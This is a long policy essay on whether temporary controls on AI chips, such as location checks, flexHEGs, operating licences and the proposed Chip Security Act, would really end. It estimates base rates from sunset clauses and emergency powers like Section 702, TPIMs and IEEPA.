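# Will Temporary Controls on AI Chips Stay Temporary? Past Emergency Powers and Ways to Build In an End

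## What a chip control is and what it means for one to end

A chip control is any mechanism on or around an AI chip that reports on the chip's use, or restricts it, on behalf of someone other than the chip's owner. AI chips are the processors on which companies train and run AI models, and many are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Interest in controlling them after sale comes largely from US export rules, which are meant to keep the most advanced chips out of China. Smugglers evade those rules, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged this at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026. Some researchers also want chips that could support future agreements between states on AI development. A control's sponsors may intend it to last only as long as the rivalry or danger that prompted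 it, but "ending" it can mean several things.

### Finding out where a chip is

Location verification is among the simplest chip controls. A computer at a known place, called a "landmark", sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Since the signal must travel both ways, a reply that takes 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look nearer. The method can typically locate a chip to about the level of a country, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025).

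The chip's identity must also be verified, which requires attestation, a signed record the chip produces of its own identity, firmware or settings. Chips already on sale can do this, because attestation often comes with "confidential computing", the hardware encryption that protects customers' data in other people's data centres.

Location verification needs only that. Its weak point is the secret key used to make the signature. Someone who extracts the key can put it in a different device at the approved address and ship the real chip elsewhere.

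### What a flexHEG adds

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is far more ambitious and is still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues set it out in April 2025 for ARIA, a British government research funder, building on a concept from co-author David Dalrymple. They are confident some version is feasible, but expect the physical security and verification methods to take several years.

The AI chip and its memory sit in a tamper-proof enclosure. If the enclosure detects an attempt to break in, it wipes the device's secrets, including the signing key. A stricter version would also destroy the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses on it. These eFuses are bits of on-chip memory that can be written only once and are designed not to be reset. A "retirement fuse" of the same kind could instead permanently disable the control and leave the chip working.

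A second processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all the data and instructions that go in and out. It can sign a receipt for each piece of work. Suppose three chips help to train a model and their receipts record X, Y and Z operations. The guarantee processors can add these up and sign a statement that the training took fewer than L operations. A foreign inspector then learns only that the total was below L.

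Besides reporting, the device can enforce a ruleset, for instance by blocking any step that would take a training run past a limit on computation. Updates signed by the required approvers can change the ruleset after sale. Depending on the configuration, the approvers could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

Owners might skip an update they disliked, so each ruleset has an update lifetime, after which it expires unless the approvers replace or extend it. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a guarantee processor that requires new firmware every three months and blocks the chip without it, though the interval is programmable. A softer design would instead return the chip to a baseline ruleset, a fixed minimum of computation that is always allowed.

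An operating licence is a signed permission, limited in time or in amount of use, without which the chip stops doing some or all of its work. It might be required only for very large training runs or for any use at all. If it is required for any use, it amounts to a remote off switch. Petrie and colleagues argue that no other kind of off switch is reliable, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block an order to stop. If the chip needs a new permission every month, the authority can stop it by not sending the next one.

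Location verification shows an authority where a chip is and leaves the chip running, while a ruleset or a licence gives the holders of the signatures a general power over the chip that they can later use in new ways. But location verification can also give control over a chip if an authority requires it to enter a restricted mode when no landmark responds, because whoever runs the landmarks can then shut down a particular chip by ignoring it. Conversely, a flexHEG that only verifies claims and enforces nothing gives governments no new coercive power.

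The proposal includes one arrangement with a built-in end. In a "binding commitment", the owner places a chip under a ruleset for a fixed period and cannot revoke it early. Dalrymple's original idea included rules about future rules, so that no later update could, say, make chips report back to a government. Petrie and colleagues think this is most likely infeasible, at least in early versions, because someone would have to define "backdoor" or "phoning home" in a formal language and then enforce the definition with firmware that nobody can ever correct. They add that the people with the power to set the rules might not choose to limit themselves anyway. This is a problem for any control that is supposed to be temporary, because a promise that no update will bring the control back is itself a restriction on future updates.

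### Three ways for a control to end

A control ends in law when its legal authority lapses, for example when a statute expires or a state leaves an agreement. It ends in practice when nobody uses it any more. It ends physically when the equipment, code and keys that made it technically possible are gone.

A chip control can end in law, in enforcement, or in the hardware, and these endings can happen years apart, in almost any order, or not at all. For example, export law might require a location check in a chip's firmware. If the law expires, chips abroad will keep responding to the check until someone changes the firmware, and the vendor may keep collecting the responses for its own reasons. If the responsible agency loses interest instead, the control ends in practice, but the law and the firmware remain in place and ready for use. A chip can also be scrapped while the law is still in force.

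The three kinds of ending differ mostly in how much effort it takes to restart the control. An agency that has stopped using a control can resume with an internal decision. After a control ends in law, restarting it takes a new statute or agreement, which may come quickly in a crisis, and every chip already in the field would still support the control. A physical end is the only one that requires someone to build and install the control again.

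Operating licences fit this scheme badly. If the authority loses interest and stops issuing them, the chips stop working or fall back to the baseline ruleset. For owners, the licence requirement ends only when someone acts to remove it, for example by issuing a licence with no expiry date or an update that deletes the check.

The technical capability also extends well beyond the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes what an international system would need around the devices: an international body, a registry of chip factories, chips and data centres, and on-site inspectors wherever the components are made. Blowing a fuse in every chip would not remove any of these.

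### What exists in December 2026

Some of this is already on the market. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. It was not a chip control at that point, because it was a tool for the chips' owners. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers (firms that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to adopt it. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits, so for those customers it is now a chip control. Nvidia imposed this control as a condition of doing business, before Congress had passed any chip-tracking law, and an expiry date in a statute would not by itself end it.

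Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which dates from May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version's main clauses. Rehman is a critic who wants faster deadlines and has no legal training. Under those clauses, the Secretary of Commerce would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes to a foreign country or changes hands within one. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. A covered chip without a mechanism could not lawfully go abroad. The quoted duty does not cover chips that stay in the United States.

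"Chip security mechanism" is a broad term, which the early text from the House China Select Committee defined as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee site added examples, starting with periodic on-site audits, and the March version also includes them. By Rehman's reading, there are about four options, any one of which is enough, and the Commerce Department chooses. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists facility inspections, company attestations (here meaning a firm's own declarations, without cryptography) and location signals that a GPU would send when it comes online. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and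 potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's own representatives told him in private, though not in writing, that they could do it.

How the control could end depends a good deal on which of these options is chosen. When a duty to hold audits lapses, little remains except the records, whereas a location signal leaves working code and a key in every chip sold.

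The March text also calls for an assessment of "enhanced" mechanisms, due two years after enactment, and the Secretary may then take up to two more years to require them. If the Act becomes law this month, the basic mechanisms are due by December 2027 and the enhanced ones might arrive as late as the end of 2030. Companies would also have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when someone tries to disable the mechanism. An owner who switched off a control because they thought it had outlived its purpose would therefore count as a suspected tamperer. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that all this would require ten more full-time employees at the bureau and cost $12 million up to 2031.

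Every date in the clauses of the Act that Rehman quotes is a deadline for starting something. None of those clauses sets a date for the requirement to expire or obliges anyone to remove a mechanism. Other parts of the bill may do so, and the negotiators could still add a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. But the duty to include enhanced mechanisms applies when a chip is exported, so its expiry would free chips not yet shipped without affecting those already abroad. A companion bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Unlike a mechanism requirement, a sales ban leaves no equipment behind when it ends.

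As of 5 December 2026 the Act is close to becoming law but has not yet passed. It is one of three export-control bills that congressional leaders want to attach to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported this plan in mid-July, and on 10 November *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (Reuters, 2026) still described inclusion as possible. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time on 3 December. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal, and the final text should appear within days. Inclusion is still not certain, since Nvidia lobbied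 last year to strip a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill.

Foster already plans a stricter bill for the new year, which would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, with a check before a chip could connect. The idea of an operating licence comes from the research literature, and the bill would bring it before Congress.

| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 | What remains if the legal authority lapses |
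|---|---|---|
| Audits and company declarations | Options under the Chip Security Act | Records of where chips went |
| Fleet Intelligence | On the market; Nvidia is making it compulsory for neoclouds outside the US | The software and Nvidia's own requirement |
| Location signals from the chip | Option under the Chip Security Act | Code and an identity key in each chip |
| Operating licences | Proposal; Foster plans a bill | A chip that still needs a licence to work |
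| flexHEG | Research proposal | Enclosure, guarantee processor, approvers' keys |

A promise that one of these controls will be temporary is usually about the law and doesn't cover what is in the last column. Anyone designing a control or judging such a promise therefore needs to ask how likely the legal authority is to lapse, and who could still switch the control back on when it does.

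## Estimating the odds from laws that had expiry dates

Chip controls are too new to show how often they end. The closest substitute is the record of powers that legislatures granted with a sunset clause. The share of those powers that ended is a base rate, which anyone judging a new control can start from and adjust.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as an ending. If a parliament lets a law expire and passes a near copy the next day, people still live under nearly the same rules. A stricter test is whether, ten years after the legislature created the power, it was gone and no successor served the same purpose. The last column below gives the result for six security powers and, for contrast, one pandemic law.

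| Power | Original term | Renewals | Outcome | Gone after ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland's Special Powers Act (1922) | 1 year | Yearly until 1928, then for five years | Permanent from 1933; repealed in 1973 in favour of a new emergency act | No |
| Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act (1974) | 6 months | Six-monthly, later yearly, with new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989 | Gave way to the permanent Terrorism Act 2000 | No |
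| USA PATRIOT Act, 16 sections (2001) | About 4 years | Two short extensions, then a full renewal in 2006; six more for the last two sections, 2009–2019 | 14 sections permanent from 2006; two lapsed in March 2020 | No |
| UK powers over terrorism suspects (2001) | Detention 15 months; control orders 1 year; TPIMs 5 years | Yearly for detention and control orders; 2016 and 2021 for TPIMs | Each scheme replaced the one before; TPIMs still in force | No |
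| Canada's investigative hearings and preventive arrests (2001) | About 5 years | None | Lapsed in 2007; Parliament revived them in 2013 | Yes |
| Section 702 of the US surveillance act (2008) | About 4½ years | 2012, 2018 and 2024, with short extensions in 2017, 2023 and 2026 | Lapsed on 12 June 2026; collection continues | No |
| UK Coronavirus Act (2020) | 2 years | Six-monthly votes; a few provisions extended by six months | Most temporary powers gone by March 2022 | Yes, so far |

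One of the six security powers (about 17 per cent) passes the test, and adding the pandemic law makes it two of seven. The security power that passes is Canada's, which came back twelve years after Parliament first created it, so none of the six would pass if the test were set at fifteen years instead of ten.

### Renewal votes in Britain and Canada

A sunset clause is supposed to make legislators reconsider a law once the panic is over. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022), a report for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, collects evidence on how they do this. It compares the wording of expiry clauses in several countries and draws on earlier studies of how parliaments applied them. The evidence consists of selected examples rather than a count of cases.

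After the attacks of September 2001, Britain gave ministers the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. When the House of Lords debated renewing that power in 2003, four lords spoke, including the minister who had proposed the renewal. In 2005 Britain replaced it with control orders, which let ministers restrict a suspect's movements and contacts without a conviction. Thirteen MPs attended the first debate on renewing control orders. The current, somewhat milder version is called Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures, or TPIMs. A Commons committee spent 32 minutes on whether to continue them for another five years.

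TPIMs are another power that has outlasted most of its use. Only two were in force on 30 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures (1 September 2025 to 30 November 2025)* (2026). The current authority for them expires at the end of 13 December 2026. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026) discusses a draft order to continue them a third time. The committee covered the order in an information paragraph, alongside orders on tenancy deposits and alcohol licensing, and not among the three measures to which it drew the House's special attention.

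Molloy and colleagues partly blame the drafting. The clauses they examined mostly require a vote before an extension and specify little about what anyone must find out first. The Canadian clause, for example, required only a resolution passed by both Houses.

But poor scrutiny can't be the whole explanation, because the Coronavirus Act was poorly scrutinised too, and most of its powers still ended on time or early. The bill became law in about four days. At the first six-monthly review, MPs debated it for little more than an hour and a half, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission complained that the government's two-monthly reports contained minimal detail. The Act also let ministers move expiry dates earlier or later. The likelier explanation is that people could see the danger receding and the restrictions had affected nearly every voter. By contrast, few people are ever subject to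 counter-terrorism powers, and nobody can announce that terrorism is over.

Canada's powers, by contrast, lapsed because a minority government lost a 2007 vote in the House of Commons to extend them for three more years. It would probably have won with a majority.

### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US agencies require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a court order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary on the community news site anoni.net, gives the official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. The main controversy is that the agencies also collect Americans' messages to and from those targets and can search them without a warrant.

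Congress renewed the power in 2012, 2018 and 2024, though the 2024 renewal came late and the power lapsed for a few hours. This year's deadline was originally 20 April. Congress extended it by ten days, then by 45 more (The Washington Times, 2026). Between the two extensions, the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal, after five-year and 18-month versions had failed (Michigan Public, *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear*, 2026). The Senate declined to take it up. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) expected the June 2026 lapse to be the first meaningful one since the law began.

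The renewal of Section 702 failed because supporters of the power distrusted the person who would hold it. Their refusal had little to do with whether the power was still needed. In early June, a three-year deal with moderate reforms seemed within reach, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed — now what?* (2026). Then President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for going after the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had supported Section 702 refused to renew it while he was the choice.

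Collection continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the whole title of the act containing Section 702 was automatically repealed on 12 June, but a transition clause keeps any "order, authorization, or directive" in effect until its own expiry date. A special court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March. Companies must still comply, and they are still protected from lawsuits. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group that wants the law reformed, calculates that this can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an individual order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

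Companies can't easily refuse. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told NPR that they would risk fines of $250,000 a day. Also, when Section 702's predecessor, the Protect America Act of 2007, lapsed in February 2008, the surveillance court ruled that orders issued under it were still binding and that it could still enforce them. That gap lasted until July, when Congress passed Section 702. Defense One (2026) raised a question that is still open this time, whether agencies may add new targets under the old approvals. The programme is slowly shrinking if they can't, but otherwise the lapse has so far changed very little.

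Three senior officials wrote to Congress in November asking for the power back. Senator Mike Rounds has described the plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). The same bill may carry the Chip Security Act. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants the renewal done before the new Congress arrives in January because he expects it to insist on "a very different 702". As of 18 November, the negotiators had not settled the matter. A week before the power lapsed, two Republican committee chairmen had urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

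Lawyers could easily add a similar transition clause to a chip statute, since they use such clauses to keep investigations from ending abruptly when a law expires. A one-year operating licence or location-check order signed the day before the statute expired would then bind chip owners for another year. So a promised end date is worth checking against the longest order anyone could issue the day before.

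Section 702 also shows that the estimated odds depend on what we count. Since 2008 it has had eight expiry dates, including those set by short extensions, and Congress let only one pass for more than a few hours. That is a rate of one in eight, but the rate falls every time Congress postpones a decision for a fortnight, even though the delay is no evidence of how durable the power is. The rate for the PATRIOT Act also depends on how we count. None of its 16 expiring sections ended on the original date, but two ended eventually, after more than 18 years. Counting whole powers at a fixed age avoids most of these problems but leaves a very small sample.

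### Does an expiry date weaken a power or entrench it?

Some critics think that sunset clauses make things worse. *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Berman, 2013) argues this from the record of American counter-terrorism laws after 2001, including a close reading of the debates in Congress. Berman argues that supporters of sunsets are often wrong to assume that the mood will be calmer and Congress better informed by the expiry date, and that they overlook how far the president dominates counter-terrorism policy. She found that when the date came, Congress was still relying on incomplete and sometimes misleading information. Sunset clauses also do harm at the start, because legislators who worry about a sweeping bill vote for it on the grounds that it will expire. The sweeping version passes, and the later review fails to trim it as intended.

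Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, defends sunset provisions mainly because they change who has to win a vote. To withdraw a permanent power, Congress must pass a new law, which the president will almost certainly veto, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. A power with an expiry date ends if Congress does nothing, and a simple majority is enough to refuse renewal, so the administration must justify the power to Congress. Lauenroth compares Section 702 with the 2001 and 2002 authorisations for the use of military force, which had no expiry dates and which he thinks Congress would have narrowed if they had. He argues that critics who say sunsets lead to overreach mistake a correlation for a cause, because sunsets and sweeping laws appear together.

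Neither side has a comparison that could settle this. Testing Berman's claim requires knowing what Congress would have passed without the sunset clause. The Senate passed the PATRIOT Act 98 to 1, so it is hard to believe the bill needed the sunset to pass, although the sunset may have made members less careful about the contents. Lauenroth has only three cases, and because the two without sunsets are about war and the one with a sunset is about surveillance, the subject could explain any difference between them.

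The later history of Section 702 gives him some support. Congress made 56 changes to it at the 2024 renewal, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain*, though supporters and critics disagree about what they achieved. FBI searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 law put the FBI's existing approval procedures into statute, so some of the improvement probably came before the vote, perhaps because the bureau knew a vote was coming. Reformers have gained ground since the lapse. Senator Ron Wyden, who has long fought for a warrant requirement, told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he has never felt so close to real reform. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* makes a similar argument about events in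 2015, when an approaching expiry date forced Congress to decide the fate of the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records.

Lauenroth is mainly describing better laws and Berman is describing laws that stay, so their positions are less opposed than they look. The legal scholar John Finn, whom Molloy and colleagues quote, thinks it a mistake to judge sunset clauses by how many powers they end, since their purpose is to make legislatures deliberate. That is reasonable for a constitutional lawyer, but a chip owner who has been told that a control will stop needs to know how often such powers end. Finn agrees with Berman on that point, having found in his international study that anti-terrorism laws very rarely expire.

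### Do emergency powers only go up?

An older argument about emergencies in general underlies the one about sunsets. The economist Robert Higgs, in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), argued that government works like a ratchet, growing in a crisis and shrinking afterwards, but never to its former size. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), reject the ratchet as an account of emergency powers, mainly because, they say, nobody has explained the mechanism. A legislature that can grant a power when people are frightened can take it away when they have calmed down, and many American wartime restrictions did not last into peacetime.

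Lauenroth quotes the lawyer Neal Katyal, who describes one possible version of the missing mechanism. A president reads a vague statute broadly, the courts defer to that reading, and the veto then protects it from Congress. Katyal calls this a "ratchet-and-lock scheme". It is a good answer to Posner and Vermeule for permanent American statutes. But an expiry date removes the lock, and five of the six security powers in the table were still there after ten years. Britain has no presidential veto at all. Another plausible explanation is that legislators fear being blamed for the next attack if they let a power expire, and they are rarely blamed for renewing an unnecessary one. Governments also come to depend on these powers, which makes them harder to give up with each year of use. The US government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section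 702.

The strict form of the ratchet thesis is false. Canada's Parliament refused a renewal, two PATRIOT Act powers lapsed, and Britain's government dropped detention without trial after the country's highest court found in December 2004 that it breached human rights law. But Higgs's own version allows for partial retreat, and the British case fits it well, because the government's power over suspects shrank a great deal and then partly recovered, without ever disappearing. Control orders replaced prison, and were then replaced by TPIMs, which at first could not force a suspect to move to another town and could last no more than two years. Parliament restored forced relocation in 2015 and raised the limit to five years in 2021.

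So governments do give powers up, as Posner and Vermeule argue, though Higgs is right that something usually remains. What remains may be too mild to matter much to someone living under the control. A chip control is different because even a dormant version leaves the keys and the code in place.

### The laws nobody remembers

All of these figures suffer from selection bias, which makes emergency powers look more permanent than they are. The figures rest on cases that people have written about, and people tend to write about emergency laws that last. The Special Powers Act is famous because it lasted half a century. If it had expired in 1923, few people outside Northern Ireland would have heard of it, and it would not be in the table.

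Some of the missing cases are easy to find. Human Rights First's *Myth v. Fact* counts ten past US authorisations for the use of military force that had sunset clauses, almost a third of all such authorisations. They include Lebanon in 1983, for 18 months, and Somalia in 1993, for about five months. American troops left Lebanon early in 1984, well inside the limit, and left Somalia in March 1994. Adding these two to the six security powers raises the share that ended from one in six to three in eight. If the table had missed one power that ended on time for every long-lived power it lists, the share would be six in eleven.

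How much weight the two added military deployments deserve is debatable. They belong in a count of temporary powers in general, but they should probably count for much less than the other cases when predicting chip controls. A deployment visibly ends when the soldiers go home, and while it lasts, it costs money and people die. Surveillance is cheaper and less visible, and so is a location check on a chip.

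A proper sample would include every temporary law a legislature passed and follow each to its end. The Israeli legal scholar Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov has studied his country's temporary legislation in this more systematic way. But temporary laws also cover taxes, housing and many other subjects, so even a complete count would give the odds for an average temporary law rather than a security law. The problem is more extreme in Australia, where since 2003 nearly all government regulations have expired automatically after ten years unless they are exempted or deferred. Many presumably lapse because they are obsolete, so their expiry rate is weak evidence of how long a contested security power would last.

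Sponsors also add sunset clauses for different reasons, which shifts the estimate in the opposite direction. Some never intend the end date to hold. When Congress passed President George W. Bush's tax cuts in 2001 with an expiry date at the end of 2010, their backers began trying to remove the date almost at once. States have also abandoned sunset reviews. In an older survey cited by Molloy and colleagues, the political scientist Richard Kearney found that 12 US states had given up their programmes of sunset reviews for public agencies, partly because of the cost and the lobbying.

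### A range for a temporary chip control

If a government creates a chip control under a law with an expiry date and says it is temporary, the chance that the legal authority will have gone ten years later, with no successor, is perhaps 10 to 35 per cent. The raw count is one in six, or about 17 per cent. The top of the range allows for forgotten cases like Lebanon and Somalia, and the bottom reflects that the only success in the count was undone after six years.

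This estimate is a judgement informed by some arithmetic. Even if the six powers were a random sample, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for one power in six ending would run from under 1 per cent to about 64 per cent. They aren't random or independent. Three date from the few months after September 2001, and all six come from the English-speaking world. The range therefore supports the claim that such a control will more likely than not outlast its first decade, but not a choice between, say, 15 and 25 per cent.

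Two features of chip controls could move the estimate. First, most of the burden would fall on foreign companies, which have no votes in Congress. Section 702 also targets foreigners, and nearly all the pressure to reform it has been on behalf of Americans, which points to the lower end of the estimate. Second, Nvidia has far more money and influence than any terrorism suspect had, and it has already lobbied Congress to strip chip rules from a defence bill. The odds are better than the record suggests if Nvidia still objects to the control when the expiry date comes, but worse if it has by then built its own business around the same mechanism.

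The type of danger matters more than either. A control tied to an event with a recognisable end, such as a treaty negotiation or a particular war, would resemble the Coronavirus Act and should get a higher figure, though one pandemic law is too little evidence to say how much higher. Rivalry with China over AI has no such end, which makes it more like terrorism. The range also assumes that the law contains an expiry date. The published clauses of the Chip Security Act don't include one, so Congress would have to act to end that control, and the chance of it ending is presumably lower still.

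## Emergency and wartime controls with no fixed end

A power with no expiry date lasts until someone acts to end it, and few people make that a priority. American export control law, the basis for today's restrictions on AI chips, began in 1940 as a two-year measure and is now permanent.

### How a two-year power became permanent

In a defence act that became law on 2 July 1940, the U.S. Congress (1940) allowed the president to "prohibit or curtail" exports of military equipment and of the machinery and materials for making it. The power was due to end on 30 June 1942 "unless the Congress shall otherwise provide". Roosevelt (1940) proclaimed controls starting on 5 July.

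Congress kept extending the power until 1949. The notes in Justia's *1994 US Code* (1994) list seven later acts that amended or extended it. By the end, more than three years after the war, the power covered "any articles, technical data, materials, or supplies".

The last extension ran out on 28 February 1949, two days after President Truman signed the *Export Control Act of 1949*. Congress now gave different official reasons for control. It cited shortages of materials first, then the military significance of some exports, and it made foreign policy one of the Act's purposes. But the rules stayed the same, because section 11 kept every regulation, order and licence from the 1940 power in force as if officials had issued it under the new Act. The 1949 Act was also due to expire, on 30 June 1951, but Congress extended it repeatedly and then passed replacements in 1969 and 1979, which also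 had expiry dates.

In the 1980s this routine broke down. Congress let the Export Administration Act of 1979 expire several times, mainly because the two chambers couldn't agree on its terms. The export regulations should have lapsed too, but each time the president kept them in force through the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate many kinds of international transactions after declaring a national emergency. He declared that the lapse of the export law itself threatened the country, then ordered officials to keep applying the old regulations. President George W. Bush's *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Final Report on the National Emergency* described the threat behind the 1994 declaration as "caused by the lapse of the Export Administration Act of 1979". *The Strange New World of United States Export Controls*, by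 the lawyers Harris and Bialos, put "national emergency" in quotation marks when discussing the practice.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a table that runs to 24 June 2026, lists six of these declarations, all titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations". They date from 1983, 1984, 1990, June and August 1994, and 2001. Going by the table's dates, such an emergency was in force for about 28 of the 35 years between October 1983 and August 2018.

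In August 2018 Congress stopped relying on emergencies to keep export controls in force. President Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act on 13 August as part of the annual defence bill, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Congress mandates permanent statutory basis for U.S. export control regime* (2018). The Congressional Research Service (2019) says the new law replaced most of the 1979 Act and gave export controls a permanent legal basis.

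The United States is still under the emergency declared in 2001 over the expiry of the 1979 Act, even though Congress has since repealed most of that Act. A few of its sanctions provisions remain in force, and officials carry them out under IEEPA. For that reason, Trump's 2025 Federal Register notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations*, declared that the emergency "must continue". A House of Representatives document of 13 August 2026 records another renewal.

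| Period | Basis of US export controls | What keeps them going | What ends them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1983, with short gaps | Acts with expiry dates | Congress votes to extend or replace the act | Congress does nothing |
| Most of 1983–2018 | National emergency | The president publishes a notice each year | The president stops, or Congress overrules him |
| Since 2018 | Permanent act | Nothing | Congress passes a new law |

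Officials were not alone in wanting to keep this power. The Cold War gave Congress good reasons to keep some controls, and when the law lapsed, the dispute was about details. But exporters had to follow much the same rules whether or not Congress renewed the law, so for most of those 35 years the expiry dates hardly mattered to them.

The government would have the same fallbacks if a chip-control law expired. The Commerce Department could probably demand the same mechanism as a condition of an export licence under the 2018 Act, and failing that, a president could try IEEPA. Drafters who want the controls to end on the expiry date should therefore add a clause barring the government from imposing the same requirement under any other authority. A later Congress could repeal that clause, but it would have to do so openly.

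### Emergencies that presidents renew every year

IEEPA was itself an attempt to limit an older wartime law. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control dealings with Germany and its allies. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2020) recounts that Congress ended many First World War powers in 1921 but kept this one because the government still held a large amount of seized enemy property. In the 1930s Congress extended the Act to peacetime emergencies. Presidents later used it to restrict exports, limit investment abroad and put a tariff on all imports.

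The Trading with the Enemy Act is still in use against one country, Cuba. On 20 August 2026, Trump extended that authority to 14 September 2027 (Colon, 2026, *Trump Extends Key Sanction Authority on Cuba for Another Year*). Unfinished administrative work in 1921 therefore helped to preserve a power that is now 109 years old. A chip control could outlast its planned end date in a similar way if an agency still had open investigations or unreturned data that depended on it.

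By the early 1970s the United States had been in a state of emergency for about 40 years, though most people had not noticed. A Senate committee formed in 1973 found four emergencies still in force, according to Little, writing for History.com: Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, one declared by Truman and two by Richard Nixon. They had stayed in force because no law required anyone to review them.

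The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was supposed to keep emergencies from continuing indefinitely. It ended the four existing emergencies and made new ones expire after a year by default, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains. The president has to publish a renewal notice to extend one.

Half a century later, far more emergencies are in force than the committee found. The Brennan Center's table lists 91 declarations. About 47 of these were in force on 24 June 2026, counting those that a president had declared or renewed in the preceding year, though a few overlapping orders make the exact figure debatable. Trump declared another on 26 August in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026).

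The yearly deadline fails because the president can renew an emergency with almost no effort. He needs no vote and no evidence, and a paragraph or two is enough. In September 2026 Trump renewed the emergency that Bush had declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, explaining that "the terrorist threat continues" (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026). The oldest emergency still running dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Trump renewed it on 3 November on the grounds that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran*, 2026). In August he also renewed the emergency over sensitive technologies in "countries of concern", which is the basis for limits on American investment in Chinese chips and AI (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National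 Emergency*, 2026).

An emergency can stay in force even after the measures taken under it end. In 2014 President Obama ended the substantive provisions of a 2003 emergency over Iraqi property but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it again in May 2026. A missed deadline doesn't always end an emergency either. One of the two Iranian emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because of a mistimed notice, but the White House then continued it.

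Presidents declared 56 emergencies under the Act by the end of 2015, long enough ago to tell whether each lasted ten years. By the Brennan Center's dates, 34 did. Of the other 22, about half were replaced by a new emergency or law with the same purpose, including five of the six export-control ones. The remaining ten or so, 18 per cent of the total, ended within a decade without a successor. That figure depends on what counts as a successor, but it is very close to the one in six found among security powers with sunset clauses. It also comes from a complete list, which avoids the selection bias in that count. Most of these emergencies are the legal basis for economic sanctions, which resemble chip controls more than detention or troop deployments do.

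Most of the emergencies that did end concerned a particular government that fell or changed course, such as Panama's in 1990 or apartheid South Africa's in 1991. A few lapsed because nobody renewed them, which is how the 1976 Act was meant to work. For example, Trump declared an emergency over threats to the electricity grid in May 2020. President Biden suspended the order for 90 days, and nobody seems to have renewed the emergency or formally ended it. This August, Trump declared another emergency over the same grid.

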